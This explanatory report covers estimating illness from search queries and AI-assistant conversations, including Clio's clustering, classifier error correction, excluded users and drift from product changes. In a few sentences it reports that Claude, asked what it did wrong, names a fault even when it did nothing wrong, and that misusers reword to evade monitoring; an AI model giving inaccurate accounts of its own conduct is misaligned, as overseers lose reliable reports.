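*Compressing Search with Language Models* (Mulc and Steele, 2024), a later Google study, used a language model to convert each of about two million cold and flu queries into an embedding, a list of 512 numbers. Queries with similar meanings get similar embeddings, so exact wording matters less than it did in the original Google Flu Trends. A misspelling such as "efluenza" is treated as much the same evidence as "influenza".

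Mulc and Steele multiply each query's embedding by the number of times people searched for it that week, add up the results and rescale the total to a standard length. This produces a list of 512 numbers that summarises the week's searches. A neural network turns the list into a value between 0 and 1, which the researchers loosely describe as the probability that an average search comes from someone with flu. They multiply that value by the total number of searches to get the estimate.

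Mulc and Steele trained the model on data from 2019 to 2022 and tested it on the 2022–23 season. Without using recent CDC reports, its national estimates were off by an average of 5.5% of the official figure. The best earlier models that combined searches with past CDC figures had errors of 5.0% to 8.6%, but in different seasons, between 2008 and 2013. Mulc and Steele did not report how well repeating the last official figure would have worked in 2022–23, so it is hard to know how difficult that season was to estimate.

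One good season is weak evidence, since the original Google Flu Trends also did well at first and later made large errors. Mulc and Steele recommend caution and say that their method is no substitute for ordinary disease reporting. The method's estimates for individual states were much worse than its national ones, with an average error of about 24% in the best version.

Mulc and Steele suggest that the approach could work wherever people type text and there is an outside figure to estimate. This would include conversations with AI assistants, which are too varied to count by exact wording.

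### Should Google Flu Trends come back?

In *Bring back Google Flu Trends*, the epidemiologist Marcel Salathé argues that public health gave up on search-based surveillance too soon. Google's estimates were reasonable most of the time, he writes, and later research showed how to improve them. He thinks the field gave up because critics found serious flaws, Google would not release the data it needed to defend itself properly, and most people had made up their minds by the time researchers had fixed the problems.

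Salathé also points out that official flu figures have their own faults, such as first releases that are late and incomplete. Kandula and Shaman add that the CDC's system counts anyone with flu-like symptoms, without requiring a laboratory test.

In Kandula and Shaman's detailed results, the CDC's first figures were more accurate than Google's corrected estimates in four of five seasons. In 2013–14, for example, the mean squared error was 0.083 for the CDC's first figures and 0.221 for the corrected estimates. The corrected estimates did better in a comparison of estimates made one week ahead, before the CDC's figure was available. These results support a narrower claim than Kandula and Shaman's conclusion, which Salathé relies on heavily, that the corrected estimates were more accurate than the CDC's first figures. A corrected Google Flu Trends would have given officials a better guess while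 they waited for the CDC's figure, but it would rarely have improved on that figure once it came out.

It also could not have fixed the faults in the official figures. Researchers train these models to reproduce the ILI percentage, so even a perfect model would reproduce the percentage's faults, only sooner. A better ground truth would help more. The CDC's annual forecasting competition moved toward one in 2021 by switching from ILI to flu hospital admissions.

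Sceptics reply that the benefits are too small to justify the effort. Katsikopoulos and colleagues' results support them, and Osthus, Daughton and Priedhorsky write in the title of a 2019 paper that internet-based nowcasts can help even a good forecasting model, "but those benefits are limited". Some would rather spend the money on existing public health systems. Salathé answers that companies already collect the digital data for other purposes, so using it is unlikely to take money away from local public health. This seems right about the cost of the data, but a search model still needs official figures for training and correction, so it would be a mistake to cut the network of doctors because such a model exists.

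Search-based models have so far been weakest at very local estimates. Lazer and colleagues thought searches would be most valuable for these, since the CDC could not easily produce them. Kandula and Shaman found much larger errors for states than for regions, especially in states with small populations, and Mulc and Steele's model had the same problem. Smaller populations produce fewer searches, which makes the signal noisier.

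### What the successful systems had in common

The flu models that worked all depended on official figures, either as a regular input or for training. ARGO received new figures every week, so its errors soon became visible and the next fitting could reduce them. Mulc and Steele's model did not need recent figures, but it needed several years of past figures for training. The COVID-19 models had no reliable figures to learn from, and Lampos and colleagues acknowledge that this made their results hard to evaluate.

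The better models could also change how much they relied on each kind of search. Unlike Google Flu Trends, ARGO could drop a misleading query and keep the rest. Modelers had to account for news coverage separately only where they lacked a steady supply of official figures to show that searches had become misleading.

Researchers also had to deal with problems in the search data itself. Djorno, Santillana and Yang (2025) found in *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing* that the quality of Google's public data had fallen. Google reports a zero when too few people search for a term, and the number of zeros in the data they studied rose by 40% at the start of 2024. Adding the raw data to a model of flu hospital admissions made its forecasts worse than using no search data.

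Grouping related terms, smoothing out random variation and removing long-term trends made the search data useful for forecasting. Forecasts that used the cleaned data were 58% more accurate nationally than forecasts without searches, and 24% more accurate for states. An analyst who tried only the raw data would have concluded that searches were useless for this purpose.

Many newer systems also combine searches with other sources, so that they depend less on any one company's data. *Internet-based Surveillance Systems and Infectious Diseases Prediction* (McClymont, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 39 studies of flu, dengue and COVID-19 and found that the more recent ones often used both searches and social media. Several flu and dengue models became more accurate when researchers added weather data. McClymont and colleagues knew of no published studies that used data from the new AI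 systems, partly because researchers had little access to it.

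## How conversations are turned into counts, and whose are counted

Google Flu Trends counted searches by their exact wording. Conversations with an assistant are too varied for that, so providers use language models to read and sort them. Anthropic's Clio, renamed Anthropic Insights in 2026, derives its categories from the conversations. OpenAI's best-known study used topics that researchers had chosen in advance. With either method, the final percentages depend on how well the model sorts and on whose conversations it received.

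### How Clio forms its groups

Clio starts from a random sample. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies the results of a Clio run on 249,834 conversations from Claude's consumer website between 25 April and 9 May 2026. Anthropic ran Clio for three outside groups that spring, including Shao and Zhao's team at Stanford.

A sample this large gives precise figures for the whole site, but not for small parts of it. A topic that makes up 0.15% of conversations would appear about 375 times, and chance would rarely move that count by more than 40. In a region that supplied 2% of the sample, the topic would appear seven or eight times, and chance could easily make the count four or eleven. The *Data Dictionary* published with OpenAI's usage figures includes a similar caution about topic shares within individual states. Search-based models had the same problem with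 small populations.

Claude then reads each conversation in the sample and answers the researchers' questions about it. Each answer records a facet, which is one attribute of the conversation, such as its topic or language. (Ordinary software can work out some facets, like the number of messages.) For the parent whose four-year-old has a fever, the answer to a question about the user's task might be "get advice on a young child's fever while the clinic is shut".

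If a question offers a fixed set of choices, Clio just adds up the answers. Free-text answers take more work, because Claude will describe two parents with the same problem in different words:

1. Embedding: a model turns each answer into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, as Mulc and Steele's flu model did with queries.
2. Clustering: a method called k-means sorts the answers into k groups. It places k centres among the answers, assigns each answer to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups settle.
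3. Description: Claude looks at a sample from each group, now called a cluster, and writes a title and a short summary.
4. Hierarchy: Clio groups the clusters into broader ones, using k-means again along with Claude's judgement. In the Stanford run, 185 clusters of user requests ended up under nine broad headings.

Analysts see only the descriptions and counts. To protect privacy, Clio also drops clusters that contain too few conversations or accounts, so a very rare topic may not appear.

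Tamkin and colleagues put the cost of running the method on 100,000 conversations at $48.81, about a twentieth of a cent per conversation. A provider could easily afford to repeat it every week.

### What the 94% score measures

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations in several languages. To generate them, they started with broad categories and divided these into narrower topics. Clio received only the transcripts, formed its own narrow clusters, and then assigned those to the broad categories. It put 94% of the transcripts in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing.

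The test shows that the long chain of steps does not scramble the data, which was a real possibility. But the artificial transcripts were written to illustrate their topics, while real users change the subject, leave out the background or paste in a document without explanation. The score also measures only whether a transcript reached the right broad category. If Clio had put every conversation about a child's fever in a cluster on adult flu, its score would not have dropped as long as both belonged to the same broad category.

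A high overall score can also hide total failure on a rare topic. A topic with a 0.15% share would have accounted for about 29 of the 19,476 transcripts, and Clio could have misplaced all 29 and still scored 94%.

Tamkin and colleagues also checked clusters by hand and found that roughly 3% of conversations did not clearly fit their cluster's description. That is a good result for finding out what people talk about. But in a sample the size of Stanford's, 3% is about 7,500 conversations, twenty times the number in a topic with a 0.15% share. The misfits would be spread over many clusters, but even a few could make a small cluster look much bigger than it should.

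Both checks dealt with the topic of a conversation. Nobody has validated facets about the user's emotional state or Claude's behaviour in the same way, and Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) tells researchers not to cite the published accuracy figures as support for those facets. The error rate of a count of anxious users would therefore be unknown.

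METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and another of the three outside groups, used a better kind of check because it compared Claude's answers with measured data. It had Claude estimate how long coding tasks would have taken without AI, then compared those estimates with completion times from an earlier study of developers. According to Anthropic (2026), the two were correlated. This is an early result, and a correlation would not reveal whether Claude's estimates were all twice as long as they should be. Still, most facets have never been tested against measured data.

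Free-text clusters are also a problem for counting because their boundaries are partly arbitrary. One parent's question may be put in a cluster on childhood illness and another's in a cluster on finding a doctor at the weekend. Anthropic warns that two runs on the same data will produce different clusters. It also estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics, yet each conversation goes into only one cluster. It recommends using fixed categories to measure how common something is, and free-text clusters to find out what those categories contain.

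### OpenAI's fixed categories

In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used a language model to assign each message in their sample to one of 24 fixed topics, such as translation or computer programming, then combined these into a few broad ones. They also gave the model up to ten earlier messages, since a message like "make it shorter" means little without them.

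The model was also instructed to answer 1 if a message was likely part of a job, with the example "rewrite this HR complaint", and 0 if not, with the example "does ice reduce pimples?" This instruction appears in Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a critique with the same title as the paper.

The researchers could not read ChatGPT users' messages to check the results. They checked the classifiers on 149 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, where people could read the text and label it themselves. The labellers often disagreed with one another. A standard measure of agreement is kappa:

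κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 when labellers always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. For topics it was 0.46, which means that if two labellers would agree on 20% of conversations by chance, they agreed on about 57%. For the quality of the interaction, kappa was only 0.13.

These numbers show that some of the questions have no clear answer, not that the model sorted badly. It is therefore hard to say what a correct count would be. Labellers would probably agree more often on whether a user reports having a fever than on whether a message counts as "practical guidance". The test set is also too small to show how well the model recognises uncommon topics. A topic with a 2% share would appear only about three times among 149 conversations.

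Thoughtful Technologist also tested the work instruction on a made-up conversation that was entirely about work except for a casual closing remark, and the model returned 0, meaning not work. Chatterji and colleagues counted messages rather than conversations, so only the closing remark would be mislabelled. The critique therefore overstates the problem when it concludes that a last message can cause a whole conversation to be misclassified. The measured share of work messages would still be slightly too low if many people end work conversations by saying thanks.

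A fixed list of categories makes months comparable, because the model sorts every conversation into the same categories, but it can hide topics its designers did not single out. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, in *How People Use ChatGPT* (a third work with that title), collected complete ChatGPT histories from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They sorted the conversations both by topics that emerged from the text and by OpenAI's fixed categories. With the first method, health and wellness was the largest theme in India, at 8.0% of conversations, and in Brazil, at 9.2%. With the second, much of this fell under general headings such as "Seeking Information". OpenAI's list has a narrower health category, but it also covers fitness, beauty and self-care, which makes it a poor guide to illness.

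Health was also the most common subject in a larger American project, Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, which gave it its own category. The project sorted 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from volunteers into 28 subjects, and roughly one in ten conversations was mainly about health and medicine.

Companies may also have reasons to prefer vague headings. Reports from OpenAI and Anthropic do not mention erotic content, according to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), although other evidence shows that people use assistants for it. The companies may have counted it under a heading such as "Content Creation and Communication", but readers cannot tell from the published percentages alone.

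Fixed lists also differ between companies. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) compares how three of them matched conversations to O*NET, the US government's catalogue of what people do in their jobs. Anthropic had Claude match conversations to groups of detailed job tasks, while Microsoft used GPT-4o and OpenAI used GPT-5 mini to match them to broader work activities. If the companies' figures for a kind of work differ, the cause could be the users, the models or the categories.

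### When the wording of a question misleads

A model's answers depend on how researchers phrase the question. When Shao and colleagues first tested each of their facets on ten WildChat conversations, the model's answers matched their own labels only 56% of the time. They made the definitions more precise and retested until 100% of the answers matched.

The final score is poor evidence of accuracy on new conversations, because the researchers had adjusted the wording to fit those same ten. Google Flu Trends had a similar problem on a much larger scale, because its developers chose queries that matched past flu seasons. Even ten new conversations would have been a weak test, since a classifier that is right three times out of four would get all ten right about once in 18 attempts.

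The team then ran the facets on 10,000 WildChat conversations to see whether the answers spread across the available categories. They measured the spread with normalised entropy, which is 0 if every conversation gets the same label and 1 if all labels are equally common. Four of the facets they highlight scored between 0.75 and 0.80. Normalised entropy can reveal a question that always gets the same answer, but it can't show whether the answers are correct, since a model that chose labels at random would score close to 1. The trial also led them to change three rating scales from five points to six, because a five-point scale let the model default to the middle value.

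*How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026), a study of Microsoft's Copilot, describes a sounder procedure. Its classifier was developed on 590 conversations and validated on a separate 756. If the classifier's wording had suited only the first set, it would have done worse on the second.

Even a separate test set helps only if it resembles the conversations the classifier will sort. WildChat contains 1,039,785 conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, mostly with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, according to *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026). Its users got free access to a chatbot in return for letting researchers publish what they wrote. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that programming was four to seven times as common in WildChat as in their donated histories. Anthropic says that WildChat leans toward casual and creative use compared with Claude's traffic. These descriptions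 are compatible because they compare WildChat with different groups of users.

The difference caused trouble in the 2026 pilot. The outside researchers tested their questions on WildChat, where they could read the conversations, before Anthropic ran the questions on Claude conversations. Some questions that had worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on the Claude data.

A researcher who wants to count people who are ill might have a model answer the question "Does the user describe symptoms?" for each conversation. The question might work well on casual conversations once the researcher tells the model to ignore fictional characters. On a service that more professionals use, the model would also answer yes for a nurse writing up a patient's notes, so the count would include the nurse, who may be healthy.

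Nobody in the pilot could open the conversations to look for such mistakes. Anthropic's staff reviewed the cluster descriptions and removed one of the Oxford team's facets because they suspected that a badly phrased question had made its clusters misleading. A reviewer can spot a description that looks strange, but an error that produces a plausible one is much harder to notice.

Questions about harm are especially risky because if researchers ask what Claude did wrong in a conversation, Claude will name something even if it did nothing wrong. Clio's instructions for describing clusters also slightly favour descriptions that clearly state harmful behaviour. Anthropic gives the example of ordinary legal guidance being described as "uncredentialed legal advice". The company strongly recommends giving the model the option to answer that nothing is notable, and not using these clusters to measure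 how common a harm is.

Letting the model label a conversation as having no task to assess changes what the percentages mean. Shao and colleagues found that 56% of the tasks they could assess were consequential or high-stakes, such as work that affects other people or is hard to undo. But 34% of conversations had no task to assess, so only about 37% of all conversations involved a consequential or high-stakes task. Anthropic nevertheless summarized the study as showing that over half of Claude conversations involved people delegating consequential tasks.

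### From the measured share to the true share

If an analyst knows a classifier's error rates, the effect on a count is easy to calculate. Let p be the true share of conversations about a topic, s the classifier's sensitivity and f its false positive rate. The measured share, m, is:

m = p·s + (1 − p)·f

The first part is the true cases that the classifier catches, and the second is the other conversations that it flags by mistake.

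Suppose that 0.15% of conversations come from people with a certain illness, and that a classifier has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 0.5%. Among 100,000 conversations, there are 150 true cases, and the classifier flags 120 of them. It also wrongly flags about 499 of the other 99,850. The measured share is about 0.62%, roughly four times the true share.

The trouble here is that the illness is rare. Few people would call a classifier with a 0.5% false positive rate bad. The classifier in the earlier flu example had a rate four times as high, yet it overstated the number of flu conversations by less than a fifth, because they made up 5% of the total.

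Rearranging the equation gives a correction:

p = (m − f) ÷ (s − f)

With the numbers above, this is (0.62% − 0.5%) ÷ (80% − 0.5%), which gives the true share of 0.15%. The correction is exact if the analyst knows s and f exactly, but small errors in f change the result greatly. The next table keeps the measured share at 0.62% and varies only the assumed false positive rate.

| Assumed false positive rate | Corrected share |
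|---|---|
| 0.4% | 0.28% |
| 0.5% | 0.15% |
| 0.6% | 0.02% |
| 0.7% | Below zero |

The correction subtracts one small number from another that is only slightly larger, so a slight error in either can exceed the difference. Sensitivity matters much less, since assuming 70% or 90% instead of 80% gives a corrected share of 0.17% or 0.13%.

Analysts have to label many conversations to measure the false-alarm rate, f, accurately enough. Among 1,000 conversations that people have confirmed as non-cases, the classifier should flag about five, but it could easily flag two or eight by chance. Two would give a corrected share of 0.53%, and eight would give a negative share. To know f to within 0.05 percentage points, analysts would have to label about 76,000 non-cases. OpenAI's test set of 149 conversations would quite likely produce no false alarms for a topic like this, which would give an estimate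 of zero for f.

An analyst who could read the flagged conversations, only 619 per 100,000, could find the total much more easily and without knowing f. Reading them would show that 120 were true cases, and dividing 120 by the sensitivity of 80% would give the correct total of 150. When privacy rules forbid reading, the analyst has to rely on error rates from some other collection, and the pilot showed that these may not hold for the conversations being counted.

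Error rates can also differ between groups of users. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* notes that automated classifiers can make more mistakes with nuanced or multilingual conversations. If f were 0.5% in English and 1% in Portuguese, an illness equally common in both groups would appear nearly twice as common among Portuguese speakers.

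### Whose conversations are missing

Even a perfect classifier would describe only the conversations it received. About half of American adults don't use chatbots, so they could not appear in any provider's log. The Pew Research Center found that 49% used them in 2026, up from 33% two years earlier, according to TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026).

Chatbot users are split between several companies' products, and they use those products differently. Google reports that work makes up 14% of conversational use of its AI. Chatterji and colleagues found that more than 70% of messages to the consumer version of ChatGPT were unrelated to work, so work made up at most 30%. Part of the gap may come from how each company defines work. Even so, an estimate from one provider's log can't simply be applied to all AI users.

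Companies then leave out some of their own users, as the table shows. The rules for Signals, OpenAI's regular publication of ChatGPT usage figures, come from OpenAI (2026), and the other rules come from studies already discussed.

| Figures | Who or what is left out |
|---|---|
| Chatterji and colleagues, ChatGPT | Business and education accounts, under-18s, people not logged in |
| OpenAI's Signals, ChatGPT | Business accounts, under-18s, people who opted out of having their data used for training |
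| OpenAI's study of growing use, ChatGPT | Banned users, under-18s, new users who sent nothing in their first 28 days |
| Shao and colleagues, Claude | Business customers, and the agent products Claude Code and Claude Cowork |

Most of these exclusions have good reasons, but they matter for some uses of the data. Flu spreads quickly among children, and a log without under-18s would include them only when an adult asks on their behalf. People who opt out of training may be unusually private, and perhaps more likely to have something sensitive to discuss. A study that leaves out banned users cannot measure how common misuse is, because it excludes many of the people responsible.

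Anthropic also removed or edited some of the Stanford results before handing them over. The changes affected 1.9% of the clusters its staff reviewed, and those clusters covered 4.28% of conversations. The company says it shared most findings about misuse and held back only descriptions of how people got around its safeguards. The affected conversations are a small share of the total but could be a large share of those involving misuse.

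The group being counted can also change from one report to the next. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* combines chat and Cowork conversations, uses a higher sampling rate and adds a new classifier. If its totals differ from those of a study of chat alone, the cause could be the change in coverage rather than a change in behaviour.

### Messages, conversations or people

A topic's share also depends on whether the analyst counts people, conversations or messages. For example, 100 people might each have ten conversations in a week. Five of them have flu, and each discusses it in two conversations. Each flu conversation has eight messages, and every other conversation has four. Flu then accounts for 5% of people, 1% of conversations and about 2% of messages.

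Official health figures usually count people or doctor visits, so the closest match from AI logs is a share of people. Many published AI figures instead count conversations or messages, which gives more weight to heavy users. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's data, participants had a mean of 162 conversations and a median of 60, so the half who used ChatGPT least contributed at most 19% of the conversations. One frequent user who worries about their health could add more conversations to a count than dozens of people who each mention an illness once.

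Counting messages adds another distortion, because some subjects need longer conversations. Shao and colleagues found that high-stakes tasks took an average of 12.4 turns, compared with 6.5 for the most trivial ones. A count of messages would therefore give each high-stakes conversation nearly twice the weight of one about the most trivial tasks. Counting conversations can also distort the results, because some people use a single conversation for everything over several months.

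The Copilot study limited the influence of heavy users by sampling people first, up to 250 from each country, and then their conversations. This suits comparisons between countries, but a global figure requires weighting the results by population, because otherwise a small country could count for as much as India.

### The AI Observatory's comparison

Outsiders can seldom check how much these choices matter, because the companies hold the data. The AI Observatory, a project by researchers at Stanford, MIT and other institutions, tried to build an independent comparison from conversations that users had agreed to share. It combined 24,521 conversations from 5,000 users, taken from seven existing datasets and covering 52 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Guo's *We still don't know how people are really using AI*. Anka Reuel, one of the project's leaders, told Guo that no independent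 source could corroborate the companies' reports.

The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude for work, concentrates on conversations that match a task in some job. In 2026, the Observatory found that Anthropic's work filter would drop 48% of the conversations in the Observatory's own sample.

The filter is reasonable in a report about work, but readers may mistake the percentages for shares of everything people do with Claude. A topic that made up 10% of all conversations would appear as 19% of the filtered set if the filter kept every conversation about it. A topic that people raise only in private life would disappear from the counts. A filter like this would therefore remove many of the conversations that disease surveillance needs, such as those in which people ask about their own fevers.

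The 48% figure applies to the Observatory's sample, which has its own biases. Everyone in it agreed to share their conversations, and people who know researchers will read them may avoid embarrassing or incriminating subjects. The sample combines seven datasets whose users were recruited in different ways, so its mix of users depends on which datasets happened to exist. Some conversations date from 2023, when the models and their users were quite different.

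Anthropic wrote in 2026, though not in reply to the Observatory, that public datasets lean toward casual use and may not reflect how most people use AI. If that is true of the Observatory's sample, the filter would probably remove less than 48% of Claude's real traffic. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the share of conversations its filter removes for each report.

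## How product changes and publicity alter the signal

The number of conversations about flu can rise because more people have flu. It can also rise because the provider changed the assistant, different people now use it, flu is in the news, somebody is trying to inflate the number, or the software that counts the conversations has changed. These other causes are sources of drift, and the count alone does not show which cause made it rise.

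### Adding a disclosure rate

The earlier equation for the measured share dealt with conversations, so it had no place for people who are ill and never tell the assistant. To estimate how many users are ill, an analyst also needs the disclosure rate, d. Let p be the share of users who have the condition. The classifier can find only those who reveal it, so p·d takes the place of p:

m = p·d·s + (1 − p·d)·f

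Suppose that 1% of users have the condition, 15% of those reveal it, and the classifier has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 0.05%. The classifier correctly flags 0.12% of all users and wrongly flags another 0.05%, so the measured share is 0.170%.

Now the provider releases an update that asks more follow-up questions, and the disclosure rate rises to 20%. The measured share becomes 0.210%, an apparent rise of about 24%, although exactly as many people are ill as before. Two other changes would produce the same number:

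| What changed | Share affected (p) | Disclosure rate (d) | False positive rate (f) | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1% | 15% | 0.05% | 0.170% |
| Users reveal more | 1% | 20% | 0.05% | 0.210% |
| More users are ill | 1.33% | 15% | 0.05% | 0.210% |
| More false alarms | 1% | 15% | 0.09% | 0.210% |

The scenario in the last row requires only four more false alarms per 10,000 users, which a new classifier or a news story could easily cause. An analyst who knew s and f exactly could rule out that row but not the two above it, because correcting for classifier errors recovers only the product p·d. Separating p from d requires outside information.

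### Changes by the company

Google's suggested searches may have inflated its flu estimates from 2011, but they were only one of many changes to its search engine. Its search blog listed 86 changes in June and July 2012 alone. Google later made a bigger change when it began answering questions itself with AI. Ricotta, Lawler and colleagues (2026), in *Search Interest in Alleged COVID-19 Treatments During the Pandemic*, cite an estimate that AI answered 1% of COVID-related searches in 2024 and more than 66% in 2025. Someone who gets an answer at the top of the page may never type the follow-up queries that a search-based model counts.

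Providers change assistants in more ways, including by replacing the model itself. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) analysed about 140,000 WildChat sessions and found that people settle on a few ways of phrasing requests within a handful of sessions. When users moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, they began to vary their phrasing again. These users chose to switch, so the new model may not have been the cause. Still, a classifier that works well on users' settled phrasing could do worse in the weeks after a new model is released.

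A release can also become a subject of conversation. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) tracked Reddit posts about AI companions before and after the release of GPT-5. Posts reacting to model changes rose immediately, and posts sharing creative work fell. Both changes exceeded the usual threshold for a medium-sized effect. If the same people complained to the assistant, a count of distressed users would rise because of the release.

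Giving an AI model memory of earlier conversations may make people reveal more. In *Tailored to you*, a randomised trial at Google DeepMind (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to an AI model about their relationships on five consecutive days. For one group, the model received summaries of the earlier sessions. The researchers counted an average of 3.34 personal disclosures in this group and 3.04 in the group without memory, a difference of about 10% that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). The model in the memory group also had different instructions, so memory may not explain the whole difference.

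The trial counted disclosures, so it does not measure d, the share of people who reveal a given condition. If memory raised d by a tenth, from 15% to 16.5%, the measured share in the example would rise by about 7%. That rise is far too small for analysts to mistake it for a flu epidemic, but they could mistake it for a slow increase in depression.

Refusal rules can raise or lower a count. An assistant that declines to discuss drug doses will receive fewer details about them, and some users will take their questions elsewhere. Others will rephrase and try again, which adds to a count of messages but not to a count of people. In Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers, the Oxford team found that refusals and disagreement from Claude were associated with users pushing back.

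Prices, age checks and access rules change who can be counted. On 5 February 2025 OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to people without accounts. In *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026) compared households that gained access that day with households that had been using Google's Gemini, and found that the first group's use of ChatGPT rose. A stricter age check would instead remove teenagers who had passed as adults from OpenAI's adults-only figures, along with anything they had said about illnesses going round their schools.

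Even the number of "searches" on an assistant depends on the product. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) tested several assistants on the same 1,000 prompts. OpenAI's GPT ran a web search for 14% of them and Claude for 83%. The share of prompts that trigger a search has also been rising, and it is lower for health than for travel. OpenAI's comparison of ChatGPT with Google depends on this share, so ChatGPT's figure could grow without anyone asking more questions.

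### How the assistant shapes its own data

Because users and assistants respond to each other, the instrument that records the data also helps produce it.

There is evidence for each half of this loop. On the user's half, *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a study of memory in AI companions, describes a three-week experiment by Lee and colleagues. When the chatbot disclosed things about itself, participants confided more deeply in return.

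Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Small Talk*, tested whether a user's earlier disclosures change how an assistant replies. They had a language model play users who revealed more or less about themselves over a conversation, then compared how four other models answered disclosures of the same depth. The answers depended on what the user had revealed earlier, particularly in whether the model accepted or challenged the user's view of the situation. Most of the differences were smaller but still detectable after four turns of shallow talk.

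Together, these findings suggest that a small change in an assistant's manner could grow over a conversation as the user and the assistant respond to each other. How much it grows with real users is unknown. Kwok and colleagues used simulated users, and the Oxford results from Anthropic's pilot show only that certain behaviours occur together, so Claude may have disagreed because the user was already pushing back.

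The assistant has more room to influence longer conversations. In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026) found that conversations about health, fitness, beauty or self-care averaged 3.13 turns, compared with 1.35 for translation. A change in the assistant's manner can therefore affect health counts more than translation counts.

A separate count based only on opening messages is a partial defence. If a new model raises the full count but leaves the opening-message count flat, the model's follow-up questions are a likely cause. The opening-message count will miss anyone who mentions a symptom later, and the assistant still has some influence on it because people learn from past conversations what is worth telling the assistant.

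### Changes in who uses the product

A search engine's users change too. After the February 2025 expansion, Shi and colleagues found no detectable overall change in searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo, but households that had searched little before cut their searches by 35.8%. If that pattern is general, search data increasingly come from heavy searchers, who may search differently from other people when they fall ill.

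New assistant users are older than earlier ones. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports that the largest increases were among adults aged 45 and over and among first-time users. Suppose that 2% of younger users and 4% of older users mention high blood pressure in a given month. If older people go from 30% to 40% of users, the overall share rises from 2.6% to 2.8%, even though the rate in each group stays the same. An analyst can remove this effect by weighting the results to a fixed mix of ages, if the company knows its users' ages.

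Weighting by age doesn't correct for users' experience. In the DeepMind trial, the group without memory also revealed more as the days went by. The fitted trend implies a rise from about 2.7 disclosures on the first day to about 3.4 on the fifth. That increase is twice the average gap between the memory and no-memory groups, though the topics changed daily, which may explain some of it. By the end, participants in all groups were also more likely to say that sharing intimate information with AI is acceptable. A provider that follows the same users for a year, to avoid changes in the mix of users, would have to account for them becoming more open.

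Ma and colleagues' study shows how badly a changing user base can distort a trend. They sorted 37,845 Australian conversations from WildChat and found that self-expression, which covers chitchat, personal reflection and role play, generally made up less than 10% of conversations until late 2024. Its share reached 34% in January 2025 and 60% in June.

Ma and colleagues suggest that people broadened their use as they became familiar with ChatGPT, and that newer models may have contributed. They also warn that WildChat's users selected themselves and that the available models changed, which seems a stronger explanation for the jump. Self-expression made up only 7.5% of conversations in the global OpenAI figures they used for comparison, and a few heavy users can change the mix of conversations on a site like WildChat. The jump is therefore probably weak evidence about Australians in general.

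### Publicity

Ricotta and colleagues compared daily US news coverage of three supposed COVID-19 treatments with Google searches for them from 2019 to 2022. Heavier coverage was associated with a same-day rise in searches of 21.3% for hydroxychloroquine, 18.3% for ivermectin and 12.8% for remdesivir. Searches for ivermectin stayed at a similar level for the next two days.

The researchers conclude that news drove searches more than the reverse. Most of their results fit this conclusion, but they also report that hydroxychloroquine searches were associated with a 30.4% rise in same-day coverage, so the direction is less certain than they imply. Many searchers were almost certainly not patients, since common searches included "remdesivir stock" and "ivermectin dogs".

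Healthy people who ask about an illness raise the false positive rate in the equation. They should be easier to recognise in conversations than in searches, because someone asking about a drug company's shares will usually say so. Worried people are harder to separate from sick ones, because a person who has just read about a new virus may honestly report a sore throat that they would have ignored a week earlier.

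Publicity about assistants can also change what people discuss with them. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Use for Mental Health*, found that social media posts linking chatbots and mental health increased more than fivefold from early 2024 to mid-2025, and noted that the surge coincided with major model releases. The timing is weak evidence that the releases caused the surge, because companies released models so often that almost any increase would coincide with some of them. But if such posts encourage more people to discuss depression with an assistant, conversations about depression will increase even if depression does not become more common.

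### Deliberate manipulation

People probably had little to gain from manipulating Google Flu Trends, but they do try to influence counts that bring attention or money. Political campaigns and companies have used various tactics to make their candidates and products trend on Twitter, knowing that journalists were watching.

People would have similar reasons to manipulate a count of conversations if it affected which drugs a health agency bought or which product received a safety warning. Anyone with a few free accounts and a script can produce convincing conversations. Doubling a topic with a 0.15% share would take about 150,000 fake conversations on a service that handles 100 million a week, but only three in a town with 2,000 a week. Local estimates, which would be the most useful to health officials, are therefore the easiest to fake.

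Counting accounts instead of conversations makes an attack harder, and so does ignoring new accounts. But in an emergency many real users may be new, and ignoring new accounts would leave them out.

People who misuse an assistant try to keep their conversations from being counted. They change their wording when they learn what triggers a response, so a falling count of misuse may mean only that they have become better at hiding it. Fear of monitoring may also silence people who have done nothing wrong.

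### Changes to the classifier

Google's original and revised flu models gave very different figures for the same weeks. A provider that uses a language model to sort conversations faces the same problem whenever it upgrades that model.

*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) documents such a change, using identical prompts sent to several chatbots every day. On 27 September 2026, Mistral, a French AI company, moved the study's account to a new interface, and the chatbot's judgments abruptly became more cautious. For five of the eight quantities compared, the daily values before and after the switch did not overlap. The main sign visible to a user was a renamed option.

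The new system's two daily runs also differed less from each other than the old system's did. Consistent results from one run to the next therefore don't show that a classifier still agrees with last month's version.

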